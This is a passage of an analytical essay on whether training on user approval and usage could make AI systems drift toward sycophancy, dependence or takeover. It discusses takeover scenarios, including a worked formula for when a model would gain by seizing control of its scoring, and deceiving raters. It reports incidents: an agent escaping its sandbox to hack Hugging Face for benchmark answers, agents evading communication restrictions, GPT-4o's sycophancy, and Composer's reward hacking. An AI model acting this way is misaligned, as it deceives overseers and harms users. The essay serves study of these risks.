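But customers can only punish faults they notice. If a fault costs a customer $100 each time it occurs, but the customer traces it to the model only once in 50 times, the firm hears about an average of $2 of damage per fault. A fix that costs the firm $5 per fault would then look like a waste of money, though it would save the customer $100. Ryan Greenblatt's experience with Claude supports this point, since the model's failures were worst where he found the results hardest to check.

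Customers may even reward a fault such as flattery. Someone who enjoys hearing a bad investment praised may lose money months later and never connect the loss to the praise. *AI as Normal Technology* concedes most of this in its discussion of social media. Market forces were arguably not enough to align the companies' revenues with the public good, and regulators were slow to act. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more heavily on recommendations. The essay attributes the contrast with transport to how easily people can trace harm to its source. A car crash immediately damages the maker's reputation, whereas researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds have done.

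Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A coding assistant is closer to transport because its failures tend to be noticed. A chat companion that slowly makes a lonely person more dependent is closer to social media, so the argument that commercial pressure will correct faults is weakest for the kind of harm the forum writer describes. Social media is evidence that faults can go uncorrected in a market for years, though the extent of the damage is disputed.

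### From a bad habit to a plan

A model that flatters someone in a chat is very different from one that forms a plan and pursues it after the chat ends. Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary business practice stops the first from leading to the second. Before an organisation lets a system make important decisions, the system has to do well at less important ones. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot ran through traffic or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

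A system might also behave well only until it had enough power to do harm. The essay acknowledges that leading models have already shown some deception, and calls it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect deception. They can also limit what the model can access and use other external protections that work whatever its motives are.

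Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, dispute the counting argument, one of the main reasons for expecting such deception. The argument, which Joe Carlsmith had set out, is that a scheming model, one that pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power, could have almost any ultimate goal and still behave well in training, while an honest model needs fairly specific goals. There would therefore be "more" possible schemers than honest models, and other things being equal, we should expect training to find a schemer.

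Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to add. Pairs of whole numbers below 10,000 give 100 million addition problems, with 19,999 possible answers. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on only 992 of these problems. There are vastly more ways to get those 992 right and nearly all the others wrong than to get those 992 and most of the others right. Yet the network learned to add. Training strongly favours some solutions over others, so counting the possible solutions is a poor way to predict which one it will find.

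This is a strong objection to the counting argument, but it isn't evidence that training avoids schemers. Addition is a simple pattern that fits all the examples. In training a chat model, "help the user" and "look helpful to the rater" may both be simple patterns that fit nearly all the examples. Networks' success at arithmetic doesn't show which of the two a chat model will learn.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that strong optimisation towards an inner objective would produce far-reaching plans. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a second program picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Given enough proposals, the system might choose a plan in which staff clean the operating room constantly and never perform the surgery. They don't expect it to choose a plan for blackmailing the hospital's managers, because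 the second program learned from ordinary medical plans and nothing in them would lead it to score blackmail highly. The thought experiment still illustrates how optimisation could harm a patient without any scheming by the system.

Many models no longer just chat, which is the strongest evidence against a neat boundary between chat habits and outside action. Scientific American reports that OpenAI was running two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one it had not yet released, through ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI can exploit known software flaws. The company had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. The agent found an unexpected way out of its supposedly isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the benchmark's hidden answers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*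 that hundreds of agents took part. In other cases, OpenAI's agents used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions, and attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the break-in a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers didn't intend. It also looks a lot like the robot that steals the paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on testing to reveal such behaviour. Testing did reveal it here, but the test itself harmed an outside company. Fortune (2026) reports that experts consider the incident far from the worst misbehaviour that safety researchers worry about, and that OpenAI had removed or reduced the model's guardrails for the test.

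Agents demonstrably act outside conversations and can take serious unauthorised steps there, but there is much less evidence that they carry a goal from one task to the next. The agents at OpenAI were trying to get answers to a benchmark, a much narrower goal than gaining power in general. They were also doing a hacking task, so their behaviour is little evidence of whether a habit of flattering users would ever lead to anything similar, which is still conjecture.

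### Whether the optimists changed their minds in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their view but stated more clearly what could overturn it. In 2025 they thought AI would gradually take over more of AI development, and that sudden recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems rapidly build better versions of themselves, was less likely. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan maintains that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, and argues that people should take that possibility seriously.

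Kapoor and Narayanan's essay on loss-of-control incidents followed in September. They write that AI safety researchers largely see the incidents as an alignment crisis that will get harder to solve as agents learn to reason covertly. They present their own view as a middle ground between those researchers and the cybersecurity community. In October, Narayanan was still defending the view in *AI as Normal Technology* on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

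Their policy advice has also stayed much the same. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, from May 2026, they argue for making society more resilient through measures that don't require extraordinary powers, and against interventions that restrict which models companies may release.

One can also think that today's faults are correctable but that the corrections will eventually stop working. Paul Christiano, who invented RLHF at OpenAI and recently joined its board, holds roughly this position in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Speaking as a private citizen, he expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

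## The view that drift becomes catastrophic later, and two accounts of how

Many people who fear a catastrophe accept, as Christiano does, that developers can correct most of today's faults. They worry about a later period, when AI systems do so much work so quickly that people can no longer tell good results from results that only look good. In one account, a capable model then takes control of whatever measures its success. In the other, companies, governments and ordinary people hand over their influence to AI systems a little at a time, without any model having to seize it.

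### A model that plays to its graders

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) gives the first account as a story about an imaginary company, Magma, and its model, Alex. Magma wants Alex to do scientific research, using a computer much as a human scientist would. The story assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that today's methods of training on human feedback are enough to produce a powerful model, and that Magma takes only the obvious safety measures. Under these assumptions, Cotra thinks an AI takeover is more likely than not. She is exploring what would happen if companies were this careless, not predicting that they will be.

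Alex goes through much the same training stages as a present-day chat model, but with RL on more varied and harder tasks. Much of its training material is about machine learning, and people rate much of its work, so it comes to understand that it is a model in training and learns what its raters like. Cotra calls this situational awareness, and compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks.

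Alex will eventually face questions that its raters get wrong. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would score better by hiding this. Modern raters presumably have blind spots too, though they can't list them. The highest-scoring policy is therefore to behave well where raters can judge correctly and deceive them where they can't, which Cotra calls "playing the training game". More careful raters leave fewer chances to gain from deception, but honesty scores as well as the training game only when no such chances remain.

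None of this is very dangerous in the laboratory. Students, advertisers and politicians also play to their audiences. The danger begins when Magma releases hundreds of thousands or more copies of Alex, which speed up research, including research on better versions of Alex. Magma's staff are soon like someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of the next three centuries. They can no longer judge individual decisions, so they reward broad signs of success, such as rising profits. Eventually the copies could score higher by taking control of the scoring than by continuing to please people.

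Cotra suggests that if Alex cared about reward, it might care about the number in Magma's records, the act of a person entering that number, or people's belief that Alex is doing well. She argues that a powerful enough Alex could secure each of these by force or fraud. It could rewrite the records and guard them, threaten the people who enter the scores, or feed everyone false reports.

Turner's objection, that RL need not produce a model that cares about reward, is weaker here than against the usage story. Cotra finds it very plausible that Alex would have other motives. She expects a takeover anyway, because Alex would probably get more of whatever it wanted if people could no longer retrain it. Ngo and colleagues make a similar argument about power-seeking, which is that power helps with most goals.

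Cotra argues that even if Alex simply wanted to help people, it would have lost points whenever honesty scored badly, so training would still have pushed it to do whatever scored well. A helpful Alex and a ruthless one would then behave identically in the laboratory, and their scores would not favour the helpful one. This is similar to the counting argument that Belrose and Pope criticise, and it has the same weakness, because identical scores don't show which motive training will find first. Cotra acknowledges this, but thinks it unwise to bet that training happens to favour the helpful motive.

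### Why the length of a model's plans matters

Both branches of Cotra's argument need a model whose goals extend well beyond its current task. As an invented example, suppose Alex earns 0.9 points per task by pleasing people and would earn 1 point per task if it controlled the scoring. Seizing control takes as long as five tasks, during which it earns nothing. Over the next 20 tasks, ordinary work earns 18 points and a successful takeover earns 15. Over the next 1,000 tasks, ordinary work earns 900 and a successful takeover earns 995. The takeover earns more only if Alex counts points over more than 50 tasks.

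A takeover can also fail. If W is the total from ordinary work, S the total after a successful takeover and F the total after a failed one, an attempt pays when its chance of success p satisfies

p > (W − F) / (S − F)

If failure leaves Alex with nothing, the 1,000-task Alex should try once its chance of success exceeds about 90%. If Magma catches an early attempt and adds a 1,000-point penalty for failure, the threshold rises to about 95%. Alex now waits for a better opportunity, but should still take it when it comes. This is why Cotra thinks that punishing warning signs would make a model more patient without making it safe. Her argument assumes that the punishment changes only the model's calculations, but it might also weaken the motive behind the attempt.

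Such a long horizon needs an explanation, because training in Cotra's story adds up reward only until the end of the current episode, meaning one continuous stretch of work. A model whose goals did not extend past the episode would have little reason to seize control unless doing so served those goals before the episode ended.

Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research has an appendix on takeover, written mostly by his colleague Alex Mallen, that offers an answer. Developers want to fix the faults that Greenblatt describes, such as sloppy work that looks finished. One natural fix is to run RL on real use of the product, or on environments that copy it, and to score the work once its consequences are clear. A model that cheats and gets caught a month later would then lose points. But this also trains the model to care about what people will find out a month later, and it rewards cheating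 that nobody ever notices. In the extreme case, a model might tamper with the code that trains it. Each time developers extend the period and the range of work that the score covers, they remove some of today's cheating but also bring the model closer to the 1,000-task Alex.

Mallen uses the broader term "fitness-seeking" for a drive towards whatever made a model succeed in training, whether reward, apparent success or something correlated with them. The appendix adds two routes to disaster that don't require a long horizon at the start. A fitness-seeking model's motives might grow more ambitious during deployment, perhaps because ambitious ideas spread from one AI to another. Or the model might help another AI or a person overthrow its developers, in the hope that the new rulers would reward it.

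All of this describes future models, whereas Greenblatt sees a jumble of habits in present ones. He says the takeover route has many complexities and caveats. He adds that training AIs to alert people to bad behaviour might not be enough, because people could see that the situation was frightening and still have no way to resolve it.

Greenblatt also names several possible futures. In "Slopolis", even very capable AIs produce poor work that looks good, including the safety research that people are relying on. In "Lurkville", AIs are scheming but haven't been caught. In "Easyland", they aren't scheming at all. He now thinks Slopolis is the most likely around the time AI takes over AI research. Lurkville is hard to identify because it looks just like Easyland from outside. Cotra sees the same problem with evidence. If researchers keep training out faults until they find no more, optimists will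 say that the method works, while pessimists will say that the models have learned what the tests look like.

That makes the account hard to refute, which counts against it to some extent. Researchers can still test it by measuring whether models can detect when they are being tested, whether they plan over long periods, and whether training on one kind of cheating leads to others. The account would be much weaker if capable models consistently planned only over short periods.

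### When every report looks good

Cotra's Alex deceives people knowingly. Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which the appendix in Redwood Research's post also draws on, reaches a similar end with very little deception until late on. AI systems take over factories, finance and defence, and people judge them by results because they can't follow the details. Early failures are easy to fix. For example, when an AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, developers start to penalise advice that later turns out to be fraudulent. Advisers then learn to avoid anything that people will eventually recognise as fraud.

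This differs slightly from avoiding fraud, but for a long time the difference hardly matters. People add auditors, cameras and satellites, and then more auditors to check the first ones. Every system learns to make sure that nothing looks wrong on any of these checks. Meanwhile, AI systems build more and more of the sensors. At the end of the story, people are dead or powerless, and machines have taken over the sensors and keep them reporting good results.

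In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gives reasons why people might lose track of such a world. AI systems would have seen far more data about their fields than any human has, think very fast and be very numerous. At present, people who apply AI to a new field often have to understand that field quite well, but Christiano expects that AI may take over the work of applying AI to new fields too.

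The story usefully illustrates how better measurement may not help, because each new sensor shrinks the proxy gap only where people look. But Christiano was describing a world where alignment is harder, and the outcome worse, than he expects. The story also assumes that every AI that could expose the fraud either goes along with it or fails to make people understand. That is a strong assumption when thousands of systems are competing and some would earn a large reward for exposing the others. Christiano defends it by arguing that the evidence might be too complicated for people to tell a true warning from a false one.

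Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree with all of these accounts of what the AI would want. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they expect a superintelligence to have goals that bear little resemblance to what its developers rewarded. Evolution shaped people to seek energy-rich food, but people invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them. Sucralose would have been hard to predict from the pressure that produced the taste for sugar. On this view, drift towards a known proxy such as approval or usage is almost the optimistic case, because people would at least know what the AI was optimising for.

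If they are right, the forum writer's specific prediction is less likely, since usage would be only one of countless goals a model could end up with. They don't think this makes catastrophe less likely, because they believe that nearly any strange goal in a sufficiently powerful system would leave no room for people. Unlike the forum writer's argument, theirs depends on superintelligence, so it gives little support to the claim that current systems could cause a catastrophe without it.

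### Whether a usage habit would extend to AI-to-AI traffic

Cotra's account and the usage story diverge early. The forum writer expects models to make people more and more dependent and later replace them. Cotra expects ordinary safety training to remove most visible faults, including the promotion of addictive behaviour. In her scenario, Alex would have stopped fostering dependence well before it took over. If she is right, success in reducing dependence would be weak evidence about the risk of takeover. A chatbot that fosters dependence today is also not at the first stage of the process she describes.

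The usage story also has a problem of its own at its third stage, where the AI discovers that it can generate more usage by talking to other AIs. "Usage" could mean several things. The model might have learned to bring people back, to exchange as many tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) as possible, or to get a high score from whatever records the usage. Returning users, tokens and scores usually rise together while the model talks only to people, but once it can talk to other AIs, it can exchange more tokens without bringing more people back.

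| What the model has learned to pursue | Does AI-to-AI chat satisfy it? | Does it still need people? |
|---|---|---|
| People return | No | Yes, though they need not be happy or free |
| Tokens are exchanged | Yes | No |
| The score is high | Only if the scorer counts it | Only until the model controls the score |

The forum writer's comparison of speeds matters only for the middle row. A system that exchanges a million words a second produces as much text as 600,000 people who each manage 100 words a minute. That output doesn't help a model that optimises for people returning. Such a model might do terrible things to keep people coming back, but keeping them alive would serve its objective. A model that optimises for a high score doesn't need the conversations either once it can edit the score, because writing down a large number takes far fewer resources than running data centres to generate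 text. Only a model that optimises for exchanging tokens, regardless of who is on the other end, leads to the ending that the writer describes.

Training may not favour that particular desire. Data from human users can't separate it from the desire for people to return, since every conversation in the data includes a person. The outcome would depend on what is easiest for the model to learn, which may not be a desire at all. For example, a habit of ending each reply with a question would earn the same reward. Two models with that habit might well keep each other talking if someone connected them, but the habit wouldn't give them a reason to look for new partners or acquire more computers.

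Training could favour tokens over people under some conditions. To save money, a developer might use AI-simulated users and reward the model for keeping them talking. Artificial partners would then satisfy the learned goal as well as people do, because the training would have included them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case in their book. Their fictional chatbot, Mink, is trained to delight and retain its users, and in one version it ends up preferring artificial conversation partners. But they present this as one of many ways a goal could go wrong, and Mink becomes superintelligent before it can act on its preference.

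The limited evidence about present models points away from a love of tokens. A model that wanted to exchange as much text as possible would drag out its work, but Claude Opus 4.5 stopped early on Greenblatt's long tasks, and he suspects that training had rewarded it for doing so. He was using the model for coding and research, so this is weaker evidence about chat. Still, it shows that the same general kind of training can make exchanges longer or shorter, depending on what the developer scores.

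Companies may have a stronger incentive than models to count machine traffic. A firm that sells flat-price monthly subscriptions loses a little money on each extra message, but a firm that charges by the token earns as much when one AI agent talks to another as when a person types. If machines became the larger customers, the firm would have good commercial reasons to serve them first, even if no model had goals of its own.

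### Losing influence without a rogue agent

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this second account for society as a whole. It begins by asking why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but the systems also need people to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much this dependence matters because nobody has ever lived without it.

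In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Firms mostly produce what people want because people have money to spend, which they mostly earn by doing work that firms need. If AI did that work more cheaply, households would no longer receive that money as wages. This could happen without anyone intending it. Replacing a slow human review with a fast automated one is a sensible decision for a manager, who may lose business to a competitor by refusing.

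The effect could be hard to see at first. Suppose people run half of an economy and AI runs the other half. The human part grows by 3% a year and the AI part by 10%. After 30 years the human part has more than doubled, so people are richer, but their share of the economy has fallen to about 12%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They also describe an absolute kind, in which people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. In a simplified model they present, wages rise during the early years of automation and then collapse before it is complete, so the early evidence would be reassuring.

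Near the end of the relative version, almost all economic activity might go into running AI, including vast computing projects for purposes that mean nothing to people. This closely resembles the last stage of the usage story, but it results from competition between firms, whereas the forum writer's account requires a model with a goal.

Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear, because it needs followers to pass it on. AI systems could in principle remove that limit by passing ideas to one another. Kulveit and colleagues offer an early and mostly harmless example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users found Sydney fascinating and posted their conversations, the posts became part of the training data of later models, and models from other companies now slip into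 the role after a few lines of prompting. The pattern spread through machines, but it still relied on people to post it.

States depend on people for taxes, labour and soldiers, and even a dictator needs people to staff the security services. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used automated police would have less to fear from its citizens. The three systems also affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Friendlier laws and attitudes then let them replace more workers, which brings in more money to spend in the same way.

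On this account, fixing individual models is not enough, because drift could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. The drift happens in companies and institutions, which pursue profit, votes or attention as they always have, but with much better tools and less need for human consent.

### Whether owners and voters can still steer

The obvious objection is that AI systems would still belong to someone. Shareholders would own the companies, and voters could tax the profits and share them out. Companies already run on rules that most customers don't understand, yet governments have still broken some of them up. If people saw that they were losing influence, they could use what remained of it to prevent further loss.

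Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might keep a good income through shares, redistribution or a universal basic income, but doubt that this would keep people in control. Owners who insisted on understanding every decision would fall behind those who didn't, so over time the owners who delegated most would survive. They also fear that each remedy available to voters would rely on an institution that the same pressures were already weakening. For instance, a state can protect workers from companies only while it depends at least as much on workers as on companies.

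Countries with large oil revenues give a rough idea of how this might go. Saudi Arabia takes no income tax from its citizens' wages and holds no national elections. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, but it was one before it found oil, and it still needs its people to work. The comparison suggests that strong institutions can survive a source of income that doesn't depend on voters, and that keeping such institutions is much easier than building them afterwards.

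So the reply shows that steering could get harder, and that it might be too late by the time most people want to try, but not that people would fail. The argument gives no rates for any of its loops, and a loop that takes 80 years leaves much more time for a political response than one that takes eight. Kulveit and colleagues admit they have no concrete plan for stopping the process, but the lack of one in 2025 is weak evidence about what voters would do under pressure.

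### What 1.5 million conversations show

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", also worked on *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The study looked for conversations that could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a check, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings.

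Severe cases were rare. Anthropic puts the rate at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. In some severe cases involving false beliefs, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were conspiring against them. In those involving actions, Claude repeatedly wrote messages to a romantic partner, and the user sent them unchanged. At these rates, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe cases involving false beliefs.

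These figures count conversations that could do harm, not proven harm. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief or acted on it appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that the user regretted in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets sending a message may never come back to tell Claude. Moderate or severe potential for harm reached about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but stayed below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use.

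The study is relevant to the question of proxies because it also covers over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but above average when they had come to believe something false. Thumbs-up ratings therefore seem to be a poor guide when the user can't see the harm. However, the comparison doesn't show what the same users would have thought of a better answer, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

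Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select among them. Selecting from more answers barely changed how often the chosen answer was disempowering. This is a better result than raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it also means that the training signal wasn't correcting the problem, at least on these prompts.

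Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. New models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or people with ordinary complaints may have stopped rating as the models improved. Users were usually handing over their judgement voluntarily. They asked Claude what to do, and it told them. Anthropic therefore concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but won't be enough.

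That willingness is the strongest link to gradual disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs alone. If such teams win because they are faster, and the humans in them mostly approve what the AI proposes, important work could stop reflecting human values while people still appear to be doing it. The study doesn't measure this. A person who lets Claude write a break-up message has lost some control over one relationship, but still has a job, a vote and money to spend.

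For the second account to come true, AI would have to become good and cheap enough to replace people in most of the work that gives them influence, and institutions would have to let it. Flattery and dependence might make people less inclined to resist, but they wouldn't make AI able to do that work. The first account depends less on institutions and much more on the model, which would need lasting goals, plans that run across many tasks, a good understanding of its overseers and the ability to hold on to power once people try to take it back.

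## What happened when deployed models learned from their users

Both accounts of catastrophe concern the future, but the first step of the usage story concerns products that people already use. The reward signal, the tests that compare candidate versions, and the company's usage target can all shape a model. The target doesn't train the model, but it gives staff a reason to adopt changes that increase usage. All three influenced the development of GPT-4o.

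### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By April 2025 OpenAI had shipped five major updates to GPT-4o, each combining many small changes that staff had tested separately. The April update changed how training used user feedback, memory and recent data, and each change looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse.

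Pre-release tests didn't catch this. Scores on fixed sets of test prompts were generally good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no launch test for it. The company still released the update because users had responded well. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day.

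Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions of ChatGPT and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B testing, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected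 that HH prolonged conversations and praised users too readily, but OpenAI chose it because of its test results.

Training produced several personalities, and OpenAI released the one that was most popular in the test, partly on the basis of a measure of engagement. That model had one of the habits that the forum writer predicts, but the reported cause is different. OpenAI's teams concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Nobody has reported that training rewarded the model for longer conversations or for getting users to return daily.

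An A/B test of this kind is also unlikely to detect rare harm. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people try each version and half of them return on a given day. The smallest rise the test could detect would be about half a percentage point, or 500 people. If the new version doubled the number of users in a mental health crisis from 70 to 140, the overall return rate would barely change. If the additional 70 came back every day, they would count in the new version's favour.

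OpenAI's correction was quick but incomplete. It restored a version from late March called GG, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people therefore kept using a version the company knew was flattering. OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o as the default until August.

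### Training on preferences before the update

OpenAI was already training models on user preferences before it added the thumbs signal in April 2025. Sam Schechner and colleagues described the earlier training in a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. OpenAI showed ChatGPT users pairs of answers millions of times a day, asked which they preferred, and trained models on a distillation of those choices. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

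Early versions of GPT-4o that had a lot of this training were not noticeably better at science or reasoning in OpenAI's own tests, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people vote between two models' answers. Some staff warned that relying too heavily on user signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using these signals in later updates because the model was so popular. One person who had worked on it described the procedure as training a model to copy users' preferences and then using it to "max out the score".

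OpenAI's account lists side-by-side preferences among the measures used to test a finished candidate, but the Journal's sources say the same kind of data went into training. A test that uses the same preferences as the training isn't an independent check. If users prefer flattery, training will add it and the model will score well on the test for it. The Journal's account also helps explain why GG was sycophantic without the April changes.

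The forum writer leaves open whether training for approval also raises usage, and the article provides some of the best evidence that it does. The shift towards user feedback significantly increased the number of people who used ChatGPT each day. A person who worked on the model called the increase "like a 'wow' bump". OpenAI therefore didn't have to reward usage to get more of it. The evidence is anonymous and includes no figures, and GPT-4o improved in other ways at the same time, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from flattery.

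### A safer model and a target for daily users

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. Such cases show that a crisis can occur alongside heavy use of a flattering chatbot, but not how often the chatbot causes one. OpenAI and others argue that some of these people might have become ill anyway. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't establish that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more.

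GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The MIT lab also found that it did significantly better in simulated crises. It still did badly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots, which is the fault closest to the one the forum writer fears.

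Some customers found GPT-5 cold, and within days OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company watches whether people return because this shows whether ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

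A goal like this doesn't enter the training formula, and staff could meet it by making the product faster or more accurate. But two months later Altman directly connected growth with training. In the "code red" memo that the Journal reported, he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and named reaching the top of LM Arena as an aim. OpenAI said it had adjusted training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balances such feedback with expert review, but it did not say how much weight each gets. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) adds that OpenAI had aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and missed.

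OpenAI finally withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though business customers could still use it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April (OpenAI, 2026, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). The company noted that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, but that figure understates the model's appeal because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, a Fortune report by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), estimates that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people. Some of them tried to rebuild the model at home.

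OpenAI also used feedback from people who liked GPT-4o to shape the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it now lets users adjust how warm and enthusiastic replies are. A user who asks for a warm tone has made a choice, unlike one who gets flattery by default. But OpenAI moved back towards what GPT-4o's admirers liked soon after moving away from it, so it seems to have repeatedly adjusted how much its models please people rather than fixed a single fault.

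### A coding model that retrains every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on its users far more directly. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses a key to accept the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

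0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. Training therefore favours silence whenever a suggestion would probably annoy the user.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but were interrupted about a fifth less often. Cursor had penalised interruptions, and the result is a counterexample to the idea that learning from users must make a product demand more of their attention.

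*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes Cursor's similar method for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. The company collects billions of tokens of real use, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then runs automated tests to catch any serious decline and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and replies arrived about 10% faster.

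Composer also learned two ways to avoid low scores. The first was to write broken tool calls. To read a file or run a command, the model has to write a tool call in a fixed format. Cursor at first threw away any example with an invalid call, so broken calls were never penalised, and Composer began to produce them on tasks it was likely to fail. The reweighting described earlier is enough to explain this. Training made failed attempts with valid calls less likely but did not penalise broken calls, and since the probabilities must add up to 1, broken calls became more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting them as failures.

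The other fault was that the reward encouraged too many clarifying questions. Part of it depended on Composer's edits, so the model couldn't lose points for bad code if it asked a question instead of editing. Suppose a good edit scores +1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 30% chance of success then averages −0.4, so asking scores better. Some of these questions are welcome, but Cursor found that the reward kept favouring them. The share of replies containing edits would have fallen sharply if the company hadn't noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward.

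Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the users are real, because people trying to get work done will object, whereas a model that cheats in simulated training just gets a higher score. They treat each hack as a bug report. This is a strong case for the optimists, since Cursor found and fixed both faults, and a company that retrains every few hours can respond quickly. But Cursor credits its own monitoring, not user complaints, with catching the excess of questions. A polite question looks reasonable to the person who gets it, so the fault was visible only in the overall rate.

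Cursor's measures of success are also similar to its rewards. Code can stay in a project because it is good or because nobody has read it carefully, and Greenblatt's experience with Claude suggests that the difference matters most on difficult tasks. As agents take on longer jobs, Cursor expects to train on less frequent judgements of complete results. That would make its method more like the extended scoring that Mallen worries about, which rewards a model for whatever still looks good much later.

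### A chatbot built to keep people talking

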